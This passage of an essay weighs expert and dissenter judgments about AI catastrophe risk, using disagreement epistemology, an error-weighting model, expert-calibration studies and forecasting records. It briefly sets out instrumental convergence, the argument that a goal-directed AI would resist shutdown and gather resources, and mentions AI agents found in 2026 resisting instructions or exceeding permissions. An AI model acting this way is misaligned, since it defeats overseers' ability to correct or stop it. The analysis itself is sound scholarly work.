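On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Much of the safety researchers' worry probably came before the job, because few people devote a career to a danger they think is imaginary, though studying the danger may also make people take it seriously. If the worry did come first, it is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Selection affects AI companies as well, since somebody who expects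 the technology to kill everyone has a good reason not to take a job building it.

Career incentives then reinforce the choice. An engineer with shares in an AI company would find it painful to conclude that the company should stop. A safety researcher's funding depends on other people believing in the danger. Independent critics are no less affected, because someone known for predicting doom, or for mocking those who predict it, could lose readers by changing their mind.

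These pressures can affect what people report as well as what they think. Field collected no personal information, so his respondents had little reason to misstate their views. In this respect, an anonymous survey is better evidence than an interview with a company's chief scientist, though anonymity does not correct for selection.

None of this by itself makes experts and dissenters equally credible. Incentives that push in different directions may not be equally strong, and a dissenter who cites the experts' incentives has to consider their own. Selection also matters. If a thousand people estimate a risk with some random error, those furthest from the consensus will tend to have the largest errors. Some outliers have seen something the others missed, but being an outlier is a reason for extra checking.

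### Arguments that anyone can inspect

Deference matters less if a person can check the reasoning directly. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied past predictions about AI, thinks expert opinion on *when* advanced AI will arrive is nearly worthless. He considers some claims about what such an AI would be like far more solid, because they depend more on arguments than on expertise. He compares this with the iPhone. Forecasters failed to predict it, but anyone who understood economics could have said that competitors would copy a successful product.

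Armstrong's example of a solid claim comes from Steve Omohundro's work on the "drives" of AI systems, which is also the source of the idea of instrumental convergence. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal if it isn't running. It also has a reason to acquire resources, which are useful for most goals. A reader can follow these steps without knowing who first wrote them down or how good that person's forecasts were, so the loss of feedback doesn't weaken the argument.

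Unlike the parity argument, this lets dissenters say that they have examined the reasoning and found it sound, or found a flaw in it, and that credentials are irrelevant.

Lewis warns anyone in that position with the example of a student who, after an introductory economics course, thinks there is a decisive argument against the minimum wage. The student reasons that firms will dismiss workers whose labour is worth less than the legal minimum, which leaves both sides worse off. But a poll of 38 leading American economists found them fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment. Those economists obviously know the introductory argument, so it is much more likely that they know something else that the student doesn't.

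How far this warning applies to AI depends on whether the experts have encountered the argument. Field's results suggest that many hadn't, so readers can't dismiss a dissenter by assuming that every AI researcher has already considered instrumental convergence and rejected it. But some evidently had, and 29% of those who knew the concept well still expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The 29% may accept that a system with goals would resist being switched off but doubt that anyone will build one.

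That doubt shows the limits of the argument, which covers only what a capable, goal-directed system would have reason to do. It leaves open how likely training is to produce such a system, how strong the tendency would be next to everything else the system had learned, and whether people would notice in time. Armstrong was fairly confident that the risk would be high if advanced AI emerged, and that confidence requires answers to these questions. They are largely empirical, so experience and track record matter again in answering them. An argument that anyone can inspect may justify taking a catastrophe seriously, but it isn't enough to support an estimate of 40%, and finding a flaw in it isn't enough to support an estimate of one in a million.

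If a dissenter believes that the experts have overlooked a strong argument, Lewis recommends showing it to them. If they change their views a lot, the argument was as strong as the dissenter thought, but if they barely change them, the dissenter should think less of it. Field's readings were a small version of this test, and the experts barely changed their views. A dissenter can always reply that the experts were too stubborn to see the point, but a crank would say the same, so the reply doesn't help tell the two apart.

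### Who has to move when nobody can prove reliability

Experts keep some advantages without feedback, though it is uncertain how much these matter here. A dissenter might say that they have no reason to change their mind until someone recommending deference shows that the experts are reliable on this question. A defender of deference could instead place the burden of proof on the dissenter. Philosophers who study disagreement have worked on this problem in some detail.

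Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* starts with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have equally good records at doing this. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably say, "The answer is $43, so she has made a mistake, so I can ignore her." Christensen's Independence principle rules this out because it requires people to set aside the reasoning behind their own opinion when they assess how much another person's opinion is worth.

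Under this principle, a worried dissenter can't discount AI researchers because they "underestimate the danger", and an unworried one can't discount safety researchers because they "believe in science fiction", since both descriptions assume what is in dispute. A dissenter may still point out, for example, that a researcher has not studied the subject or has a financial interest in the answer.

Independence covers how to assess the other person, but not how to revise your view afterward. Christensen considers two rules for this. Under the first, you must move toward the other person's view *unless* your independent assessment gives you good reason to think you are the better judge. Under the second, you must move *insofar as* it gives you good reason to think the other person is at least your equal. The rules give the same answer when there is plenty of evidence about both people, but different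 answers when there is little, which is the situation the parity argument describes.

To choose between the two rules, Christensen imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. The man disputes almost everything you believe, including that you are sane. If you set all those beliefs aside, you can't show that you are the better judge, so under the first rule you would have to move toward his view. You wouldn't have to under the second rule, because you also have no good reason to think he is your equal. Christensen prefers something like the second rule, since the first leads to doubting everything.

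Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reaches a similar view by asking when it should bother us that something unrelated to the truth has shaped our beliefs. In one example, you read some data on pet therapy during an experiment and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell you that they used hidden images to push half the participants toward that conclusion, but they can't say which half you were in. You should now be less sure. The experimenter might also have been manipulated at some point, as anybody might, but has no particular reason to think so and can keep the same beliefs. In Vavova's terms, you have evidence that error is probable, while the experimenter faces only the possibility of it.

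Vavova therefore holds that people must lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, not whenever they lack independent reason to think they are reliable.

On her view and Christensen's, a lack of feedback alone doesn't oblige a dissenter to defer, because it is an absence of evidence about reliability and puts no special burden on either side. This supports the parity argument, but two things prevent the dissenter from simply carrying on.

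First, the loss of feedback doesn't remove all the independent evidence about experts. In Christensen's fuller statement, the pressure to revise depends on how likely the other person is to be sincere, how well informed they are, how likely they are to have reasoned correctly, and how strong the evidence for each of these is. Without feedback it is much harder to judge whether AI researchers reason correctly about catastrophe, but it is still fairly easy to find out whether they are well informed about AI. So there is less pressure to defer to them than if they had a good record, but more than there is with the man in the hat.

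The disagreement itself is also evidence. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that students from Oxford mostly accepted a certain philosophical distinction and students from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both had heard the same arguments. Cohen thought the two schools equally good, but at least one had led most of its students to a wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. He could have stayed confident if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic and so more likely to sway students without good reasons.

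A dissenter who relies on parity is in Cohen's position. They have said that their judgment and the experts' are equally good on this question, but they know that the two have led to very different answers, so at least one must be badly off. Since they claim no advantage, they can't assume that the experts are the ones in error. Someone might object that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence, so perhaps nobody has made a mistake. Vavova replies that people can still fail by their own standards, for example through bias or wishful thinking, and that evidence of such a failure still counts.

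### Why disagreement can't make anyone the better judge

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) argues that it leads to absurd results to give your own view somewhat more weight than an equally good judge's because you know how carefully you reached it. Suppose you and a friend consider yourselves equally good judges of horse races. You watch a long series of races together and disagree about who won many of them. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right in each disagreement, then after 20 disagreements you would be about 95% sure that you had been right more often than your friend. You would conclude that you were the better judge without having learned the official result of any race.

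The example fits forecasts of AI catastrophe well because it also lacks feedback. After years of argument, a dissenter and the AI researchers both have a record of disagreements. The dissenter may remember dozens of times when the researchers seemed to be talking nonsense, and mistake those memories for a record of being right.

Elga concludes that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own, but his view is much less demanding when two people also disagree about many related questions. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. She therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion and needn't meet her halfway.

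People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about related questions too. Field found that opinions came in two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected AIs to have drives toward self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Someone in either cluster can judge most of the other side's related opinions to be wrong and decide that these people are not peers.

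If Elga is right about Ann, it seems that dissenters could discount the experts, and the experts could discount dissenters for the same reason. Christensen isn't convinced. He points out that Ann knows plenty about Beth that doesn't depend on their disagreement, such as that she is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. That seems right, and some of the related questions about AI can also be checked, unlike the question of whether people have souls. People can find out whether AI agents resist instructions or exceed their permissions, and they did find out some of this in 2026. A dissenter who wants to dismiss researchers for being wrong on related questions should begin with the ones that can be checked.

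The most pessimistic possibility is that outsiders can't tell who the experts are. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a subject a cognitive island if it takes expertise to evaluate other experts. This happens when non-experts have no test of expertise they can use, either in the subject itself or in another subject linked to it. Morality and art are plausible examples. Nguyen doesn't think finding an expert in such a subject is hopeless, but warns that people with poor judgment may use it to pick bad experts, who then reinforce that judgment.

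AI catastrophe meets the first condition, because outsiders can't test who is good at predicting it. Whether it meets the second depends on whether skill at answering checkable questions about AI carries over to predicting catastrophe. If it does, outsiders can use those questions to find people worth listening to. If it doesn't, they run a serious risk of choosing experts because those experts share their opinion, and a dissenter who kept switching groups of experts until one agreed with them should suspect that they have done this.

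### A model of the weights

How the loss of feedback affects experts and dissenters depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty it brings, as a small model shows. In the model, one expert and one dissenter estimate the same probability *p*, and their estimates are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The model assumes that the available evidence best supports one credence and that each person's estimate misses it by a random error. The standard deviation (SD) gives the typical size of that error, and the variance is the SD squared.

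If the errors are unrelated and neither person leans systematically high or low, the most accurate weighted average gives each person a weight proportional to one divided by their error variance:

expert's weight = (1/σ²ₑ) / (1/σ²ₑ + 1/σ²_d),

where σₑ is the SD of the expert's error and σ_d the SD of the dissenter's.

Suppose that on questions with feedback, the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds and the dissenter's have a standard deviation of 1.5. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI. An error of 0.5 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6, and an error of 1.5 does so by about 4.5. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance (0.25 for the expert and 2.25 for the dissenter) gives weights proportional to 4 and 0.44, so the expert gets 90% of the weight and the dissenter 10%.

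Now the expert and the dissenter turn to a question without feedback, and each has an extra error with an SD of 2. If these extra errors are independent of each other, the variances rise by 4, to 4.25 for the expert and 6.25 for the dissenter, and the weights become about 60% and 40%. The expert keeps the old advantage, but it is small next to the new error. The parity argument is right in the sense that losing feedback can greatly narrow the gap, even when it hurts both sides equally.

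If both people have the same extra error, the weights stay at 90% and 10%, but both people become far less certain. This could happen if nobody knows how AI systems will behave once people can't switch them off, and both people have filled that gap with the same mistaken assumption. Their estimates are then wrong by the same additional amount in the same direction, and no choice of weights can remove that error. The weights can still reduce the original error, which is much smaller for the expert.

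| What happens to the errors | Expert's weight | Dissenter's weight | SD of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback available: SDs of 0.5 and 1.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Each adds an independent error of SD 2 | 60% | 40% | 1.59 |
| Both add the same error of SD 2 | 90% | 10% | 2.06 |
| Expert adds an independent error of SD 2.5, dissenter one of SD 2 | 49% | 51% | 1.79 |

The actual extra error is probably partly shared and partly independent, because everyone lacks the same crucial observations but people guess differently about what those observations would show. If each part made up half of the extra variance, the weights would be about 65% and 35%.

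The distinction also matters for surveys of large groups. Lewis points out that averaging 100 people's guesses of the number of sweets in a jar makes the typical error ten times smaller. This works only if the errors are independent. If AI researchers all share an error with an SD of 2, averaging thousands of their estimates will still leave an SD of 2. A large survey can measure very precisely what researchers think without bringing us much closer to the right answer.

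### What parity would require

In this model, the expert and the dissenter deserve equal weight only if losing feedback hurts the expert more. The expert's variance started out 2 lower (0.25 versus 2.25), so the expert's independent extra variance has to be 2 higher than the dissenter's. If the dissenter's extra error has an SD of 2, the expert's must have an SD of about 2.45, which is why an SD of 2.5 puts them almost level. Equal losses never quite make the weights equal, however large the losses are. With independent extra errors of SD 4 each, the expert still gets 53% of the weight. A dissenter could fairly call that close enough, but would first have to show that the extra errors are that large and mostly independent.

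Experts might lose more than dissenters. An AI researcher may apply intuitions from ordinary training runs to a situation where those intuitions fail, as Kahneman and Klein's warning about the limits of skill suggests. A dissenter who never had those intuitions can't be misled by them. Selection into AI companies could also push researchers' estimates down together, although a lean in one direction calls for correcting their estimates as well as giving them less weight. But to show that experts do lose more, someone would need evidence, beyond the lack of feedback that both groups share, that the experts' special errors are larger than their special knowledge and larger than any errors special to dissenters.

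Even if they established parity with the experts, a dissenter at 40% and a dissenter at one in a million would both have to move a long way. Averaging the first dissenter's 40% and the median AI expert's 3% in log-odds, with equal weights, gives about 13%. For the dissenter at one in a million, the same calculation gives about one in 5,700, roughly 176 times the original estimate. If the expert's estimate gets 60% of the weight, the results are about 10% and one in 2,000.

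To keep their estimate, a dissenter would need to give the expert's opinion no weight. That would make sense if the expert's opinion contained no information. But the dissenter argues that the two opinions are equally good, so the dissenter's would contain no information either, and there would be no reason to keep an estimate of 40% or of one in a million.

A lone dissenter's position gets worse when there are many experts. Elga accepts that if you have 99 peers who have each assessed a question independently, your own assessment should count for about a hundredth of the total. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so a hundred of their opinions should count for far fewer than a hundred independent ones, but surely for more than one. To justify keeping most of their original credence, a dissenter needs some sign of being the better judge, and if nobody can check the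 answer to a question, that sign has to come from something other than feedback on that question.

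## Checking in other fields whether measured skill carries over

The main reply to the parity argument is that experts constantly face tests on adjacent questions, and that those who do well on them deserve extra weight on the target question too.

Nobody can measure directly whether such skill carries over to AI catastrophe. But people who deal with nuclear accidents, volcanoes and invasive species also rely on expert judgments that can be checked only very late or never, and some have studied whether testing the experts first helps.

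### Scoring experts before listening to them

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor safety that drew on expert judgment. The experts disagreed widely, so regulators had to decide whom to believe. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against real data, a method known as the classical model. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used it, on subjects including radiation, volcanoes, dams and gas pipelines.

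Each expert answers the client's target questions and calibration questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the analysts know or will soon learn. The experts don't know those answers. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who gives 20 as the 5th percentile and 90 as the 95th thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between 20 and 90.

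Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the scoring with the example of an expert who gives such ranges for ten quantities. About one of the ten true values should fall outside its range. If the expert's probabilities are right, the chance that three or more fall outside is 0.07, the chance of four or more is 0.01, and the chance of five or more is 0.002, so an expert with five misses was either extremely unlucky or overconfident.

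The full score also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the expert's medians. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares *pᵢ*, and call the shares that actually turn up *sᵢ*. For *N* questions, the analyst calculates

G = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares drift apart. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that someone whose percentiles were right would get a G at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

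An expert could do well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so there is a second score, for *information*, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The weight is proportional to the product of the two:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information,

except that experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. Within a panel, information usually varies by a factor of about three and accuracy by several factors of ten, so nobody can make up for being wrong by being precise.

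Colson and Cooke's main example concerns a question whose answer nobody can ever check. Rothlisberger and colleagues studied the damage that invasive species had done to the Great Lakes after arriving on ocean-going ships. They asked nine experts what fishing, wildlife watching and water costs would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to those ships. The 13 calibration questions were about the real figures for 2006, which government agencies published only after the interviews.

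The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than two billionths. The expert with the narrowest ranges on the target questions had the lowest accuracy score. Only two of the nine experts received any weight. Their combined answer scored 0.93 for accuracy on the calibration questions, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the simple average's ranges were 34% wider.

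Established specialists often score poorly on questions about their own field. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of some 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another tracked their colleagues' experience and publications but not their performance. These results count against picking AI experts by reputation, but they don't show that amateurs would do as well as specialists, because no amateurs took the tests.

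### Whether a good score predicts the next one

A weighting scheme will look good on the questions used to set its weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that on those questions performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, with a combined score 3.36 times as high on average. (Their later article uses a slightly different version of the weights and counts 31 wins.) These wins are therefore little evidence that measured skill carries over to other questions.

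For a harder test, they set the weights with 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%. In a study with ten questions, they set the weights with eight and scored the result on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the weights made no difference, a result that good would occur about one time in a thousand. But the average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44, and in the worst study the performance-weighted answer scored less than half as well as the simple average.

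The advantage that survived came from narrower ranges. On fresh questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the simple average, but their statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high, meaning that their stated uncertainty was somewhat less reliable. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues had found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions, so the narrower ranges reflected more than added confidence. Still, somebody estimating the risk of a catastrophe may care more about whether the range contains the true value than about how narrow it is, which is a reason to consider the simple average.

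Robert Clemen (2008) was the first to press this point, asking in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then found none in 40.

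Cooke's reply was that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight, and their combined forecast is a correct 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, which makes the first expert look four times as good. The new weights give tails a probability of

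0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the analyst then scores this forecast on the very tail that was removed. The same thing happens in reverse with each head. Over ten tosses, the procedure makes the combined forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

The objection seems right, and it weakens the critics' negative results, but it doesn't show that performance weights work, and Cooke has a stake in the method. Larger splits also favour the method, which is better evidence. Combining the 33 studies with 40 earlier ones, Colson and Cooke count wins for performance weights in 54 of the 73. So experts who do well on some calibration questions probably tend to do well on others in the same study.

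In nearly every case, the analysts tested the weights on other calibration questions, because the target questions had no known answers. Applying the weights to more calibration questions is a much shorter step than going from adjacent questions to AI catastrophe. Only two of the 45 earlier studies later obtained answers to their target questions, and none of the 33 newer ones did.

Cooke and Goossens describe a few panels that provide more evidence. In one, five managers and analysts at an investment firm estimated published office rents in large Dutch cities, along with future rents for the firm's own properties, which were known a year later. Over all 31 quantities, performance weights scored 0.82 for accuracy and equal weights scored 0.005. This is encouraging but not a clean test, because the firm's rents were counted as calibration questions in these scores. It was also a small step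 from office rents in a city to rents for particular buildings a year ahead.

Another panel estimated each day's opening price on the Amsterdam Stock Exchange from the previous day's close. These experts scored 0.95 for accuracy, one of the best results in the collection, yet predicted the price no better than a historical average did. They judged their own uncertainty well but knew nothing that the market had missed. Someone with no special insight into a question can therefore still get a good accuracy score.

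Calibration questions can have little to do with what experts know, even when they look closely related to the subject, and this should worry anyone designing tests for AI experts. One panel was asked to forecast space debris over the following ten years. Its calibration questions asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had never learned the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random.

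### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Researchers using the classical model rarely wait to learn the answers to their target questions. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work suggested that political specialists forecast poorly, did wait. Most of his questions covered the next one to five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he added a few with horizons of 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year answers became known in 2022.

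In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. In 1997, 34 took part, eleven of them specialists in proliferation and nine in border changes and secession. The others were highly educated generalists. Forecasters in both years estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and the 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change.

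The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
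| Effect size of the difference | 0.40, favouring specialists | 0.08, not significant |
| Average chance given at 25 years to changes that happened | Specialists 72%, generalists 52% | Specialists 37%, generalists 41% |
| Growth in error per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The effect size is the average gap between the two groups' scores divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. An effect of 0.40 is moderate.

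Proliferation specialists forecast better than generalists at every horizon, including 25 years. They had a professional reason to exaggerate the danger, but they didn't simply predict more of it. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This is a useful precedent for AI safety researchers, whose critics suspect them of raising false alarms because their jobs depend on the danger. It suggests that spending a career on a danger doesn't have to make someone worse at judging it.

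The border specialists had no such advantage, and everyone's accuracy on borders fell 2.5 times faster as the horizon grew. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that when specialists have an advantage on short-range forecasts, accuracy may also decline more slowly over longer ranges. If so, testing AI experts on questions about next year could reveal something about their forecasts for 2050. But the suggestion rests on only two topics, one with a specialist advantage and slow decline and the other with neither, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

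One of the forecasters wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces held most of them back, except in South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The proliferation specialists' pattern of forecasts suggests that many of them shared this view and that few outsiders did. The view didn't require much calculation. Tetlock and his co-authors think that four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or inducements could make it stop.

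The authors acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which turned 65% of all forecasts into zeros. Tetlock had also picked slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period was fairly calm. In addition, the whole advantage in proliferation depends on three countries, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate pieces of evidence, but a country that goes nuclear within five years has also done so within ten and within 25. The result is therefore less reliable than an effect size of 0.40 suggests.

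### How one war would have changed the scores

To see how much their results depended on luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had turned out differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have shrunk to 0.36. If Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded, border specialists and generalists would still have been about equal.

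In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave it 5% over ten years and generalists gave it 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, averaging 0.01 against the generalists' 0.06 over the 10-year and 25-year questions (lower is better). A single nuclear war in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

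This has to happen whenever the better-scoring group is also the less worried one, since years without a catastrophe always favour it. Tetlock and his co-authors point out that we will never know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises people much more for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. That changes forecasters' incentives, but it can't make up for the lack of a war to test their forecasts against.

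The same data allow a more direct test of whether skill on a related question carries over to forecasting a catastrophe, though the authors don't present it that way. People's forecasts of nuclear proliferation had almost no correlation with their forecasts of nuclear war (between −0.07 and 0.15, depending on the horizon), even though the two seem closely related, since more countries with bombs means more countries that could use them. Higher forecasts of war went instead with a general belief that nuclear deterrence is fragile, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.77. The specialists had forecast proliferation better and given war a lower probability over ten years, but on the longest horizon they were close to the generalists, giving a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century against the generalists' 42%.

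These results come from only 34 people, so they are uncertain, but they suggest that a forecast of catastrophe can depend mostly on a person's broad view of the world, even when that person has measurable knowledge of a related subject. Similarly, Field's survey of AI experts found that opinions about catastrophe correlated with whether the experts generally saw future AIs as tools or agents. A good record at forecasting AI benchmarks would not show which of those views is right.

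### When carry-over is likely, and whether AI qualifies

Skill is most likely to carry over when the same knowledge answers both the calibration question and the target question. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank calibration questions on this basis. The best ones ask for predictions in exactly the target's subject, and the last resort is a question about the past in a neighbouring subject. When a parasite turned up in an oyster species it had not infected before, analysts had to rely on neighbouring subjects, asking about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species. Hanea and Nane say researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to such neighbouring subjects.

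Someone who accurately predicts when models will be able to do AI research, or which safety controls will fail, has answered part of the question about catastrophe. The rest is how systems would behave once nobody could switch them off, and how governments and companies would respond. Cooke and Goossens say that expert judgment makes sense only where related measurements exist. It isn't needed for the speed of light and can't be used to work out what a god would do, but toxicologists can use it to estimate a poison's effect on humans from its effect on animals. AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the last two cases. The tests of 2026 are a bit like the animal studies, except that toxicologists can also draw on many other poisons whose effects on both animals and people are known.

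Whether skill carries over also depends on the form of the question. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task will transfer to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the second skill. A forecaster has to judge how much a jump in capability would raise the chance of losing control, and how much losing control would raise the chance of mass death. Most of the adjacent questions with quick answers require estimating only a single number.

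Very small probabilities are also hard to check, because no realistic track record can support an estimate of one in a million. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 unrelated events a one-in-a-million chance each, and none of them happens. Even if the true chance of each event were three in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance that none would happen (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The forecaster would therefore need a theory of why catastrophe is nearly impossible, and would have to defend the theory itself. A dissenter's estimate of 40% is easier to test, since a few dozen forecasts near 40% are enough to show roughly whether such events happen 40% of the time, but it is hard to find that many events comparable to the end of the world.

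Stable and well-understood causes also help. Countries need known materials and engineering to build a nuclear bomb, and Tetlock and colleagues think this may explain why specialists did better at forecasting nuclear proliferation than border changes, where political science has less to offer. They also expect accuracy to fall faster when events become more frequent than before or when history contains many close calls. AI capabilities have grown along fairly regular trends, which forecasters can use. But Tetlock chose subjects in which less than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years, whereas the length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled every few months. A forecaster's experience of today's models could go out of date long before 2100. Political questions about AI, such as whether rival companies or countries would agree to stop, look more like the border questions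 than the nuclear ones.

Finally, the record has to include some of the bad outcomes. The proliferation specialists could show that they weren't just optimists or pessimists because three countries did go nuclear and many others didn't. The record on nuclear war contained nothing that could separate skill from a calm temperament. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, except that the calmer group is the generalists, who here are superforecasters. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can help because some people expected them and others didn't. Questions about how often such incidents will happen and how serious they will be would test calibration much better than questions about benchmark scores.

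AI catastrophe therefore meets these conditions only in part. It is reasonable to give more weight to the catastrophe forecasts of someone who has done well on adjacent questions, but the studies support only a modest increase. The best performers' advantage fell by more than half even between calibration questions in the same study, and catastrophe differs from those questions far more than they differ from each other. Treating a forecaster's benchmark record as a record on catastrophe repeats the space debris panel's mistake.

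This reply to the parity argument also helps some dissenters. The classical model gives most credentialed specialists little or no weight when they do badly, so anyone who defends experts by appealing to adjacent questions must accept the results whoever comes out ahead. A dissenter who has forecast AI incidents better than AI researchers would have a claim to extra weight, but one who has never made a checkable forecast would not. The researchers' claim depends on whether they have beaten generalists on questions about AI, as the proliferation specialists did on bombs, or merely know more about the subject, like the specialists on borders.

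## Checking the record of forecasts about AI

Computer scientists have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since 1950, and more recently they have competed against generalists in forecasting tournaments. That record is the most direct evidence of whether they forecast AI better than other people do.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong's low opinion of expert predictions about *when* advanced AI will arrive draws on his work with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) first asked whether experts were likely to be good at this task. They took their criteria mainly from James Shanteau's list of task features and added some from Kahneman and Klein.

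According to that list, experts tend to do well when they are judging something that doesn't change, when it is an object rather than somebody's behaviour, and when they agree about what they are looking at. They also do better when the problem is fairly predictable and comes up repeatedly, and when people accept that experts will sometimes be wrong. Finally, it helps if experts get feedback, can analyse the problem objectively, can break it into parts, and have tools to help them decide.

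Predicting when human-level AI will arrive does badly on nearly all of these features. The only one Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in its favour is that everybody expects some errors. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. But they thought experts could improve their chances by splitting the problem up, testing a model against data or making interim predictions, and they were surprised by how few had tried.

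They then looked at 95 dated predictions from a database that went back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. According to the paper, experts had made 62 of the predictions and non-experts 33. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. If this was right, it was good evidence for the parity argument, because it suggested that AI researchers and journalists were guessing in the same way.

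The result came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and its eight possible entries included "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken that label to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agree this was a mistake.

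So an expert who gave a reason for a prediction could count as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, a prominent AI theorist, counted as a non-expert, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

Armstrong regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters actually worked on. AGI researchers try to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

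| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
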